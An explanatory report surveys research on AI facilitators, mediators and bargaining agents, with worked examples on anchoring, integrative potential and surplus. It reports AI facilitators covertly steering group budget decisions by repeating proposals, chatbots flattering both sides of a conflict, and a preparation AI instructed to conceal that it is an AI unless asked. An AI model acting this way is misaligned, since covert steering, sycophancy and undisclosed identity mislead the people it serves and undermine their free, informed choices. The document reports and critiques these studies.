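T is the total variation among the nine percentages, calculated as the sum of their squared distances from 33.3. W is the part of that variation that comes from members giving different amounts to the same charity, so it uses each percentage's distance from its charity's average. If all three members choose the same uneven split, W is 0 and the score is 100.

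| Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 40/40/20 | 30/40/30 | 58 |
| 80/10/10 | 70/20/10 | 70/10/20 | 97 |
| 40/30/30 | 30/40/30 | 30/30/40 | 0 |

Within each group in the second and third rows, members differ from each other by exactly the same amounts, but one group scores 97 and the other 0. The score is high when people share a clear favourite and low when they all want something close to an even split. A facilitator that led groups to more even compromises could therefore lower the score without increasing disagreement. This probably doesn't explain the results, because the conditions were also similar on simpler measures of the distance between members.

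| Study 2 | No facilitator | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Average agreement after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
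| Words from the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in members' turns | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither version significantly improved agreement. One reason is that scores had little room to rise (a ceiling effect). Without a facilitator, the median score after discussion was already 100, so at least half of these discussions ended in complete agreement.

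But the ceiling doesn't fully explain the result. A quarter of the discussions without a facilitator ended with a score of about 72 or less, and an AI that helped those groups could have raised the average. The researchers also recruited enough groups to have a good chance of detecting a small improvement.

Study 1 found no significant difference in agreement between the models either. Agreement rose by an average of 27.9 points with Claude, 26.2 with Gemini and 17.3 with GPT-5 mini. People still liked Claude least, and it also wrote the least. GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, almost six times as many as the three people combined.

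### How the money moved

The AI facilitator changed what groups agreed on, although it did not change how much they agreed. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women, which invests in women-led organisations, 5.5 percentage points less when the AI asked questions and 3.8 points less when it summarised (p < 0.001).

If every group had counted equally, the two shifts together would have cost the charity only about $65 of the $6,281 that Study 2 paid out. But if a city council were dividing $10 million between three services, a 5.5-point shift would move $550,000.

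This finding is exploratory because the researchers had not planned to look for steering. With nine charities and two versions of the AI, they had 18 chances to find a difference, and about one would typically fall below p = 0.05 by chance. A result below 0.001 is harder to attribute to chance, but it may still overstate the evidence if the test counted a group's three members as independent, since members of the same group tend to end up with similar splits.

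Groups with Gemini in Study 1 also gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without AI. Study 1 had no rounds without AI, so the comparison wasn't randomised and the evidence is weaker.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AI steered groups by repeating unusual proposals. In one transcript from Study 1, a group was discussing two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had proposed a 40/40/20 split, another had chosen 50/50/0 but was willing to change it, and the third also preferred the animal charities. Gemini included the 50/50/0 split in five messages within 86 seconds, and everyone accepted it.

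Gemini did ask twice whether anyone wanted to keep some money for the orphans. All three members also leaned towards animals from the start, so they might have reached the same split without it. The transcript shows how repetition could influence a group, but not how often it does.

### How one proposal becomes an anchor

An anchor is a number that pulls people's judgements towards it. Suppose Ana and Ben each want to give a charity 40% of the budget and Chloe wants to give it 10%. Assume that during the discussion, each person moves halfway from their own number to the average of all the numbers in the chat.

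If each proposal appears once, that average is 30. If the AI repeats Chloe's 10 twice, for instance in a summary and then when asking whether everyone could accept it, the average of the five numbers falls to 22.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Group's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 40% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| After each proposal appears once | 35% | 35% | 20% | 30% |
| After the AI repeats Chloe's proposal twice | 31% | 31% | 16% | 26% |

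The charity loses four points because of the repetition. The gap between Chloe and the others shrinks from 30 points to 15 either way, so someone who looked only at the gap would miss this loss.

Real people don't follow such a simple rule, but older research supports the idea that repetition makes an opinion seem more common. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, asked 177 students to read comments from a discussion about preserving open land in New Jersey. Students who read one comment in favour estimated that 57% of the state's homeowners agreed. The estimate rose to 66% when the same person made the point three times and to 72% when three people made it once each. Two repetitions by one person therefore raised the estimate about three-fifths as much as comments from two more people.

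The pattern was the same among students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken. However, in a later experiment about a political party's views, repetition had no effect when people already knew where the party stood. Members of a three-person chat can see who proposed what, which may protect them in the same way. But an AI that repeats a proposal might make it seem more legitimate than its author could, because people expect a facilitator to be neutral.

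Repetition may not be the only cause of the charity result. The summarising AI should have repeated proposals more, yet the one that asked questions moved more money away from the Global Fund for Women. Asking people for reasons might favour charities whose work is easier to picture, though nobody tested this. In one round without AI, a participant objected that the women's charity was "too vague".

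An AI can also supply the anchor itself. In another transcript, GPT-5 mini listed three possible splits before anyone had proposed one, and two members later chose from the list. Designers can instruct the AI not to do this, as in Study 2, but the shift in that study happened anyway. They could also have the AI list every member's current split once, in the same format, and never ask the group to accept one person's proposal. This would remove the extra repetitions in the example, but it might make the facilitator less useful to a group running out of time.

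These discussions lasted only five minutes. Longer ones might give people time to question an anchor, or give the AI more chances to repeat it. The experiments also had no human facilitators, who might steer groups just as much when they summarise. The results therefore show a risk of using an AI facilitator instead of none, but not that a person would be more neutral.

### Feeling included without speaking more

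In Study 2, inclusion was the most common reason overall that people gave for preferring a discussion with an AI. It was mentioned by 90 people who chose the summaries and 106 who chose the questions. Nobody who preferred having no facilitator said it made them feel included.

Yet turns were no more evenly distributed with an AI facilitator. The researchers measured inequality as the variance in the number of turns each member took, which averaged 2.22 without a facilitator. The variance would be lower than that in a group whose members took four, five and six turns, and higher in one whose members took three, five and seven. Participation was already fairly even, so this measure also had little room to improve.

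Córdova and colleagues found that the AI facilitator in their hiring experiment helped groups choose the right candidate but had little effect on inequality in how many words people wrote. In the city experiment, GPT-4o drew more facts out of the quietest members, but Alsobay and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how people rated their group's dynamics.

People in the charity study may not have felt more included with an AI. Right after each round they rated how heard and understood they had felt, and the average was 4.4 out of 5 with either AI and 4.5 without one. They reported feeling more included only in their comments, where they were explaining a choice they had already made. Someone who liked the AI for its summaries might mention inclusion because it sounds like a good reason. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more when the AI was steering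 them, but their questionnaires did not ask about trust.

If the feeling was real, they call it an "illusion of inclusion". This may be too harsh, because turn counts are weak evidence of whether anyone listened. *Feeling heard* (Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg, 2023) identifies five components of the experience: a chance to say what one wants, the listener's attention, empathy and respect, and a sense that speaker and listener understand each other. A member who writes twice and sees both points summarised accurately could reasonably feel more heard than one who writes six times and gets no reply.

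Feeling heard can also matter to people who don't get their way. Roos and colleagues cite research on fair procedures that found people value being able to express their views even when doing so doesn't influence the decision. In their own surveys, feeling heard predicted how people intended to behave in a conflict better than related measures such as intimacy did. The surveys measured intentions rather than behaviour, and the link may not be causal. Still, an outvoted school board member who feels heard is probably more likely to keep working with the others.

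The risk is that people feel heard by the group when only the AI has responded to them. Suppose a nurse warns that a new rota leaves the night shift short. The AI thanks the nurse and includes the warning in its summary, but nobody else on the ward discusses it. The nurse may then stop raising the problem, wrongly believing that colleagues have considered it.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by checking whether other members respond to a person's points or can recall them afterwards. Parisi and colleagues recommend that future studies measure this uptake, but did not measure it themselves.

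### When is influence acceptable?

A facilitator can't avoid influencing a group. If it leaves Chloe's proposal out of a summary, it favours Ana and Ben instead. Influence is easy to defend when it helps a group find a correct answer, as it did in the hiring experiment. But there is no correct way to divide money between women's rights and clean oceans, so any standard for influence has to depend on how people came to change their minds.

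In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose deliberative polls as the standard for judging an LLM's influence on people's views. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the public answers policy questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree and then answers the same policy questions again. If talking to an LLM changes people's views in a similar direction, Hewitt and colleagues take this as initial evidence that its influence is acceptable. People with different politics could accept this standard because it doesn't require them to agree in advance on which views an AI should encourage.

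The researchers used results from four American polls, which together covered 65 proposals on 12 topics, such as taxes, voting and how chatbots should behave. They then had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters discussed one of the policy topics for about ten minutes, and the rest talked about travel.

Views on the political proposals changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and views on the chatbot proposals by 1.30. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with an LLM. This pattern was statistically significant for both sets of proposals (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so discussing policy seems to have caused it.

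The six models had similar effects on people's views, but people rated them quite differently. For example, they found DeepSeek's model more compelling and enjoyable than GPT-5. As in the charity study, how much people liked an AI was a poor guide to its effects.

The results only partly matched those of the polls. The polls brought people's views closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the LLMs did neither. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this might be because LLMs tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they did not test this explanation.

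They also warn that an LLM could produce the same shift as a poll in a different way, and that disagreeing with a poll isn't always bad. For example, an AI might give people a relevant fact missing from the briefing material. The benchmark is therefore better used as a warning sign than as a training target.

### Bringing in a missing point of view

Another way to judge influence is by whether the group has considered the people who are absent. For *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) built a tool that listens to a discussion and creates personas, fictional people with a background and opinions, to represent those the decision would affect. They tried it in an assembly of 19 students discussing how to make their campus more sustainable.

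The tool often suggested local business owners, and some groups then added questions about costs for small businesses to their list for an expert panel. Students said it helped them consider views they had missed, but one warned that it could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". Fulay and Roy note that LLMs predict the opinions of minorities less accurately and can caricature them. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to represent absent people.

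In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped the answers of more than 12,000 people in a Dutch climate survey and had an LLM turn each group into a persona. During a discussion, the AI picks the persona whose views are most clearly missing. It shows the group a card that describes the persona and explains why its perspective is absent, then argues for that perspective using evidence from a collection of documents.

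Sixteen students in four groups discussed offshore wind farms and compulsory energy improvements for homes. Each group discussed one topic with the persona AI and the other with an AI that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. Both AIs interrupted every two and a half minutes.

The researchers wanted to reduce group polarisation, in which people who lean the same way become more extreme after talking to each other. Most groups with the persona AI moved away from the side they had initially favoured, while two of the four groups with the AI that sought common ground moved further towards theirs. Students also said the persona AI did more to bring in new arguments, while the other was better at finding agreement.

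This evidence is suggestive at best. With only four groups, one or two people could account for the pattern, and Xia and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than conclusive. The study also had no groups without AI, and like-minded groups often become more extreme on their own, so the AI that sought common ground may have failed to prevent polarisation rather than caused it.

### Would either standard detect the charity result?

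As it stands, *DeliberationBench* would not detect this anchoring effect. None of its 65 proposals asks people to choose between charities or divide a fixed budget. Its conversations are also one-to-one, so the AI has no proposal from another member to repeat. A model could therefore pass the test and still anchor a group on one member's figure, such as Chloe's 10%.

Researchers could extend DeliberationBench by holding a deliberative poll on the nine charities and comparing the results with those of AI-facilitated groups. If well-informed people also gave less to the Global Fund for Women after deliberating, the AI's influence would look more acceptable. But researchers would have to examine each charity separately, because the benchmark measures the overall match across many proposals, and a good overall match could hide a large shift on one of them.

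The persona approach would do better in some cases, such as the group that gave everything to animals, where nobody argued for the orphans and a persona could have. The example with Ana, Ben and Chloe would also count as polarisation under the measure used, because their average started at 30%, below an even share of 33%, and fell further to 26%.

However, the same measure would count the same steering as less polarisation in a group that liked the charity more. If the AI lowered that group's average from 45% to 41%, the charity would still lose four points, but the group would have moved away from the side it initially favoured.

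A persona can also steer the group's decision, since the AI chooses whose viewpoint is missing. If it always spoke for the orphans, they would probably get more money. But Xia and colleagues' AI presents the viewpoint openly and explains why it chose it, so members can disagree. Members would find it harder to object to a summary that mentions one proposal more often than the others, because few would notice.

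The 5.5-point shift is an average across many groups, so even someone who read a whole discussion closely could not see it. Parisi and colleagues found it because every group in Study 2 also had a round without AI. A company that used the same facilitator in all its meetings would have no such comparison.

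## Mediating disputes between people

Someone buys a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund, and each posts a bad review of the other. They need a deal that both prefer to walking away, rather than help taking turns to speak.

Hale and Gratch used this dispute to compare AI and human mediators. Their scoring method also shows why an obvious compromise can be a bad deal.

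### What a deal is worth

The buyer and the seller disagree about four issues. Each person divides 100 points among the issues according to how much each issue matters to them. The buyer's weights here are the ones Hale and Gratch used, and the seller's are invented.

| Issue | The buyer wants | Buyer's weight | The seller wants | Seller's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | A full refund | 57 | No refund | 15 |
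| Seller's review of the buyer | To have it withdrawn | 16 | To keep it up | 10 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | To keep it up | 14 | To have it withdrawn | 60 |
| Apology | One from the seller | 13 | One from the buyer | 15 |

A party's points for a deal are the sum, over all the issues, of the weight times the level achieved:

points = Σ (weight × level)

The level is 1 if the party gets what it wants on that issue and 0 if it doesn't. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both parties. Joint points are the sum of the two parties' points. Each party gets zero points for walking away.

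Suppose the buyer and seller split the difference on the refund, the seller withdraws the review of the buyer, and nothing else changes. The buyer gets half of 57, plus 16 and 14, for a total of 58.5. The seller gets only 7.5, half of 15, because the review that matters most to the seller is still up.

If the buyer instead gets a full refund and both withdraw their reviews, the buyer gets 57 + 16 = 73 and the seller gets 60. Both are better off than with the compromise.

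| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, only the seller's review withdrawn, no apology | 58.5 | 7.5 | 66 |
| Full refund, both reviews withdrawn, no apology | 73 | 60 | 133 |
| Full refund, both reviews withdrawn, both apologise | 86 | 75 | 161 |

The apologies add 28 joint points because this scoring counts only what each person receives. It does not include how hard it can be to apologise while feeling wronged.

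How much room there is for such trades depends on how far the parties' priorities differ, which is the dispute's integrative potential. Hale and Gratch calculate it as one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights:

integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ × ‖s‖)

Multiplying the two weights for each issue and adding the results gives b · s = 57×15 + 16×10 + 14×60 + 13×15 = 2,050. The length of a list, ‖b‖ or ‖s‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which is 62.2 for the buyer and 64.4 for the seller. The similarity is therefore 2,050 / (62.2 × 64.4), or about 0.51, and the potential is about 0.49. The potential would be 0 if both had the same weights, and 1 if neither cared about anything that mattered to the other.

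A potential of 0.49 is high. Participants who played the seller gave an average of 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting the buyer's review removed. A seller with the average weights would have a potential of only about 0.08 with this buyer, because both would care most about the refund. Sellers varied a lot, so some disputes had far more room for a trade than others.

The weights are also less reliable than the arithmetic makes them appear. When participants stated their priorities again after the dispute, their answers correlated only moderately (0.58) with their earlier ones.

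### Testing mediators without disputants

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), an early test of LLM mediators, used invented disputes that stopped after four messages, such as a quarrel between neighbours over noisy dogs. GPT-4o and human annotators each chose from 13 kinds of intervention, such as suggesting a break or turning attention from the past to the future, and wrote a message to the parties. Evaluators then compared the results without knowing which were GPT-4o's.

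Evaluators rated GPT-4o's choice of intervention as good as the human's or better in 62% of the 50 disputes. The result was close, as they preferred GPT-4o's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, with nine ties. GPT-4o had a clearer advantage in the messages, where its version was rated as good or better in 84% of disputes. Evaluators found GPT-4o's messages smoother, and marked people down for misunderstanding the dispute or saying who was at fault.

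But the annotators were the researchers themselves. None had experience as a mediator and none was a native English speaker, which probably helped GPT-4o on style. Nobody received the messages either, so the test couldn't show whether they would have calmed anyone down or led to a deal.

### An AI mediator in live disputes

In Hale and Gratch's experiment two years later, a human participant played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer in each of 164 disputes. The researchers randomly assigned each dispute an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The human mediators were online workers rather than professionals, and they received the same instructions as the AI.

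Sellers could earn up to $3 extra for a good deal and nothing extra if either side walked away.

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 0.38 | 0.07 | – |
| Disputes that ended without a deal | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |

The clearest result was a drop in negative emotion in the seller's messages after the AI mediator spoke. GPT-4.1 scored the anger, fear and sadness in the messages just before and after the mediator spoke, and the combined score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.01). The score did not fall significantly with a human mediator, or at the moments in unmediated disputes when the AI would have spoken. The unmediated disputes are an important comparison because people tend to calm down after an outburst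 anyway.

The score is more reliable for anger than for sadness or fear. When people rated a sample of the same messages, their anger ratings agreed moderately well with GPT-4.1's (a correlation of 0.58), but their sadness and fear ratings hardly agreed (0.10 and 0.03). The score also covers only the seller's next message, so it may miss anger that a seller still feels but doesn't express when replying to a proposal.

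Mediators don't always aim to reduce anger. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express emotion freely, since it can reveal what they care about. Slaw's *AI in Mediation* (2026) adds that tone, hesitation and fatigue carry some of the most important information in a mediation. An AI mediator that reads only text misses most of these cues.

The AI was also much more specific. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. One of its messages proposed either an apology in exchange for the seller removing a review and giving store credit, or a return for a full refund with neutral updates to both reviews. A typical human message said that both sides would have to compromise, which gave them no specific proposal to accept or reject.

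This should help most when the parties' priorities differ, and the results tentatively support that. The AI's advantage over human mediators in joint points seemed to grow with integrative potential, but the trend was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). It was significant for the seller's points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16).

Because a walkaway scores zero, this result could come from better deals or from more deals in the disputes with the most to gain. The analysis also left out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that an AI mediator creates more value than no mediator.

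The experiment was inconclusive about whether an AI mediator affects how often people settle. The AI group had the fewest walkaways, but chance could easily explain the differences between groups (p = 0.53). The groups were so small that the results are compatible with an AI mediator cutting walkaways by about 25 percentage points compared with no mediator, or raising them by about 11.

The buyer was always an AI, which probably made the AI mediator's job easier. Its proposals had to persuade only one person, and GPT-4o may respond to a well-worded package from another language model more readily than an angry customer would. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that the results may not carry over to disputes between two people.

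Both the human and AI mediators could also see each party's weights. In the worked example, anyone who knows that the seller gives 60 points to one review and only 15 to the refund can quickly find the better deal. The human mediators used this information far less than the AI did, so the experiment is a reasonable test of who makes better use of known priorities. It does not test who is better at discovering priorities, which real parties don't list in advance and may hide.

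### Preparing people before they meet

Professional mediators often talk to each party separately before the joint session to learn what they want. Many skip this step because it takes time. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive conversation with the parties beforehand in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases.

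Bergen and Kraus built an AI to do this preparation. It has four modules, all based on GPT-4o, that run in a fixed order.

1. The prediction module reads the conversation and estimates the person's priorities, emotional state and willingness to cooperate.
2. The dialogue module uses these estimates to ask questions, moving from what the person wants to what they could trade and how the others might see it.
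3. The critic module checks each message before the person sees it and can send it back for rewriting.
4. The summary module turns the finished conversation into a report for a human mediator.

In Study 1, 38 students each played one of three roommates in a dispute over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student prepared for eight to ten minutes with either the AI (20 students) or a professional human mediator (18).

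The AI predicted people's preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95, and its predictions improved as the conversation went on. Mediators don't normally express their impressions as numbers, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

Both kinds of preparation increased people's trust in the mediator and their confidence that everyone could benefit from the negotiation. Neither made people feel significantly more ready to understand their roommates' point of view, although the AI had instructions to work on this. The students never negotiated, so the study can't show whether the preparation led to better agreements.

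The AI also affirmed what people had said more often than the human mediators did, in 36.6% of its messages compared with 18.9% of theirs, and some students found it too positive. People's ratings of how important the disputed issues were rose by 0.20 points on a five-point scale after they talked to the AI, but fell by 0.36 points after they talked to a human.

Bergen and Kraus interpret this as people becoming more fixed in their positions. The groups were small, so chance could explain some of the difference, and the AI may have differed from the human mediators in other ways that affected the result. The result is still worrying, because preparation is supposed to make people more flexible.

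The critic module had done little to stop this, rejecting just 2.6% of messages in Study 1. One supportive sentence is harmless, so a check that judges each message separately can approve every message in a conversation full of praise.

For Study 2, the researchers instructed the dialogue module to affirm less, challenge vague answers, and ask people what they would do if their preferred solution failed or if a roommate saw the matter completely differently. They also made the critic stricter, and its rejection rate rose to 22.2%. Among 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human mediators' rate.

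People still became more confident about negotiating. Their trust in the mediator rose by 0.41 points, compared with 0.67 in Study 1, but this time the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). People may find it harder to trust a less flattering AI, but the two groups were too small to tell. Bergen and Kraus don't report whether the new version stopped people from holding more firmly to their positions, which was the reason for changing it.

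### How agreeing with each side can harden a dispute

Sycophancy is researchers' term for an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. It leads an ordinary chatbot to give one person bad advice, and it can lead an AI mediator to give both people in a dispute bad advice that conflicts.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured how often chatbots tell both people in a conflict that they were not at fault. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, the forum had judged the writer not to be at fault. They gave each chatbot the original post and, separately, a version told by the other person, and each time the chatbot had to say whether the writer was at fault. The table shows the results.

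| | In the consumer app | Through the developers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

In some quarrels nobody is to blame, and a forum's verdict isn't necessarily correct. The chatbots also had to give a verdict and nothing else, whereas a mediator wouldn't give one. Even so, in almost half of cases, ChatGPT would have told both people in a quarrel that they weren't at fault if each had asked. The results differ between the columns, so a company can't judge its own mediator by how the same model behaves in the public app.

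An AI that tells people they are right can make them less willing to repair a conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either flattered them or didn't. Compared with the other group, those who used the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

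They also trusted the flattering AI more and rated its answers as better. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore tend to favour the version that makes disputes worse.

One possible reason is that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, as Cheng and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint of the work.

The jersey dispute shows how this could prevent a deal. Suppose that at first the buyer and the seller would each accept anything worth at least 50 points. A full refund with both reviews withdrawn gives them 73 and 60, so they can settle. Each then describes the dispute to a flattering AI, feels more clearly wronged, and raises the minimum to 75. Now no deal without apologies is good enough for both. If both apologised, they would get 86 and 75, just enough to settle, but flattery makes people less willing to apologise.

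The numbers in this example are invented, and no study described here followed a dispute in which both sides had consulted a flattering AI first. Cheng and colleagues measured what people on one side of a conflict intended to do. But some evidence supports each step in the example, and an AI could drive the two parties apart even if it treated them identically.

A mediator in a shared chat has less opportunity to do this, because the seller can read whatever it writes to the buyer. The danger is greater when the parties prepare privately, and greatest when they consult their own chatbots, which no mediator controls.

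An AI mediator can be kind without taking sides. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the AI's replies separately from their content, and a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. So an AI can tell the buyer that it must have been upsetting to receive the wrong present for a sick child, without agreeing that the seller is a cheat. Designers may find warmth and sycophancy hard to separate in practice, since Klem and Peters cite evidence that training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic.

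### Neutrality, confidentiality and voluntary agreement

Human mediators already have rules about most of this. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, are the best-developed set discussed here. They have the force of law only if a court or regulator adopts them, and they were written with only human mediators in mind.

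A mediator must be impartial and appear so. Mediators have to disclose any relationship that could raise doubts about their impartiality, and withdraw if it undermines the process. For an AI mediator, that relationship is often with whoever runs it. If an online marketplace earns a commission from sellers and supplies the AI that mediates their disputes with buyers, the buyers have reason to ask how the AI was set up, even if its messages look balanced. Bias in the model is harder to disclose than a business relationship because the company may not know about it.

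**Confidentiality.** A mediator who meets one party privately may not pass on what that person said, "directly or indirectly", without consent. This is harder than not repeating it, because the private information that helps an AI find a deal that benefits both sides can leak through its proposals. Suppose a seller admits in private that the buyer's review matters far more than the money. If the AI then suggests a refund in exchange for withdrawing the review, the buyer may guess how much it matters and ask for more money. The AI could ask the seller's permission first, or offer both sides several packages at once so that no single one reveals much.

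The summary that Bergen and Kraus's system writes for a human mediator raises a similar problem, so people should know about the summary before they start talking. Software also creates a risk that a discreet person doesn't, because many tools use what people type to train later versions, as the Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) warns British mediators.

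**Voluntary agreement.** The parties decide whether to settle and on what terms, and a mediator may not push them to settle for the sake of a higher settlement rate. For the same reason, the Model Standards advise against fees that depend on the result. The human mediators in Hale and Gratch's experiment were paid this way, with a bonus that grew with the value of the deal and fell to zero if anyone walked away. This is harmless in a role-play, but a company that chose or trained its AI mediator by how many disputes it settled would build the same incentive to press for settlement into every case.

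Scoring a walkaway as zero also has this bias, because it makes any deal look better than none. A buyer with a strong legal claim might do better in small claims court than by accepting half a refund. In Tan and colleagues' test, one human-written message told a person to delete a picture of someone else because keeping it was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both would enjoy, and the evaluator preferred its message. That message was neutral, but the person in the picture would not have learned from it that the law might be on their side. The Model Standards address this by having mediators tell people, where appropriate, that consulting other professionals is important.

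People also can't freely agree to a process they don't understand. Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* tell mediators to disclose the technology they use, get every party's informed consent and let anyone who is uncomfortable opt out. Bergen and Kraus's dialogue module would fall short of this, because its instructions were to introduce itself as the person's mediator without mentioning AI, and to admit to being an AI only if asked. Disclosure won't prevent the effects of flattery, though. In another of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies had much the same effect whether people thought they came from an AI or from a person.

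Some disputes shouldn't be mediated at all. A mediator who learns of domestic abuse between the parties must take appropriate steps, which may mean ending the session. The triggers for Hale and Gratch's AI, such as hostility and deadlock, were enough for a quarrel about a jersey. But in a divorce, one party may politely agree to everything out of fear, which would set off none of these triggers.

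Rules written for AI are newer and mostly voluntary. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) cover risks and safeguards, and include a sample statement telling participants that a mediation uses AI. They are the first instrument dedicated to AI in mediation, according to slides published by UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations commission on trade law. According to the same slides, the European Union's AI Act treats out-of-court dispute resolution as potentially high-risk where it has legal effects. The slides also list independent accuracy tests with published results as one option for regulators.

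Most of this guidance assumes a human mediator is using the AI. Two online dispute resolution bodies advise that practitioners remain responsible for any decision they make with AI's help, as reported by UMass Amherst (2026). A divorcing couple whose mediator relies on a poor AI summary can complain to that mediator. But when a buyer and a seller settle through an AI working alone, as in Hale and Gratch's experiment, there is no practitioner to hold responsible, and the company running the AI may also run the marketplace and want the dispute closed.

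## AI agents that bargain on people's behalf

A bargaining agent, unlike a mediator, works for one side, so a better price for its owner may come entirely at the other side's expense.

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $30 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $70. These limits are their reservation prices. The $40 gap between them is the surplus, the value a sale creates by moving the bicycle to someone who values it more.

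| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $38 | $8 | $32 | $40 |
| Sale at $65 | $35 | $5 | $40 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A tougher agent for the seller might raise the price from $38 to $65, which moves $27 from the buyer to the seller but creates no value. An agent creates value when it closes a worthwhile deal that people would have missed, finds a buyer who wants the bicycle more, saves its owner time, or trades concessions across several issues, as in the jersey dispute. It can also destroy value by closing a bad deal. If the buyer would really pay only $20, a sale at any price leaves the buyer and seller $10 worse off in total.

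### Project Deal

The reservation prices above are invented, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), two AI agents got $38 and $65 for the same broken folding bike. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in Slack. They couldn't consult the employees before closing a deal.

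Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants learned which market was real only after a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then met to exchange the goods.

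| Opus compared with Haiku | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |

These differences are substantial in a market where the median price was $12. The model also seemed to matter more than the owner's instructions. People who told their agent to bargain hard didn't sell significantly more items or pay significantly less, and their items sold for more mainly because they had started with higher asking prices.

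People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their loss. On average, they rated the fairness of deals at 4.06 and people with Opus rated it at 4.05, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. These averages are weak evidence, though. If one end of the scale meant the deal favored the buyer and the other end meant it favored the seller, an agent that won good terms in both roles would still average about 4.

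The rankings are more informative. Twenty-eight people were represented by Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, and ranked the two sets of purchases and sales without knowing which model had made them. Seventeen preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.345). With so few people, a modest preference for Opus could have gone undetected. These participants could compare the results side by side, but in an ordinary market, someone whose agent sold a bike for $38 wouldn't see that another agent would have got $65.

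### Gains and transfers

The price differences in Project Deal are transfers, since every extra dollar for a seller came from a buyer. The two extra deals per person could be a net gain, but only if they didn't replace deals other people would have made.

Say Ana would pay $70 for the bicycle and Ben $50. A sale to Ana creates $40 of surplus, and a sale to Ben creates $20. If Ben has the stronger agent and it buys the bicycle first, Ben makes one more deal, Ana makes one fewer, and the total surplus is $20 lower than if Ana had bought it. If Ana has the stronger agent, the number of deals is the same, but the bicycle goes to the person who values it more.

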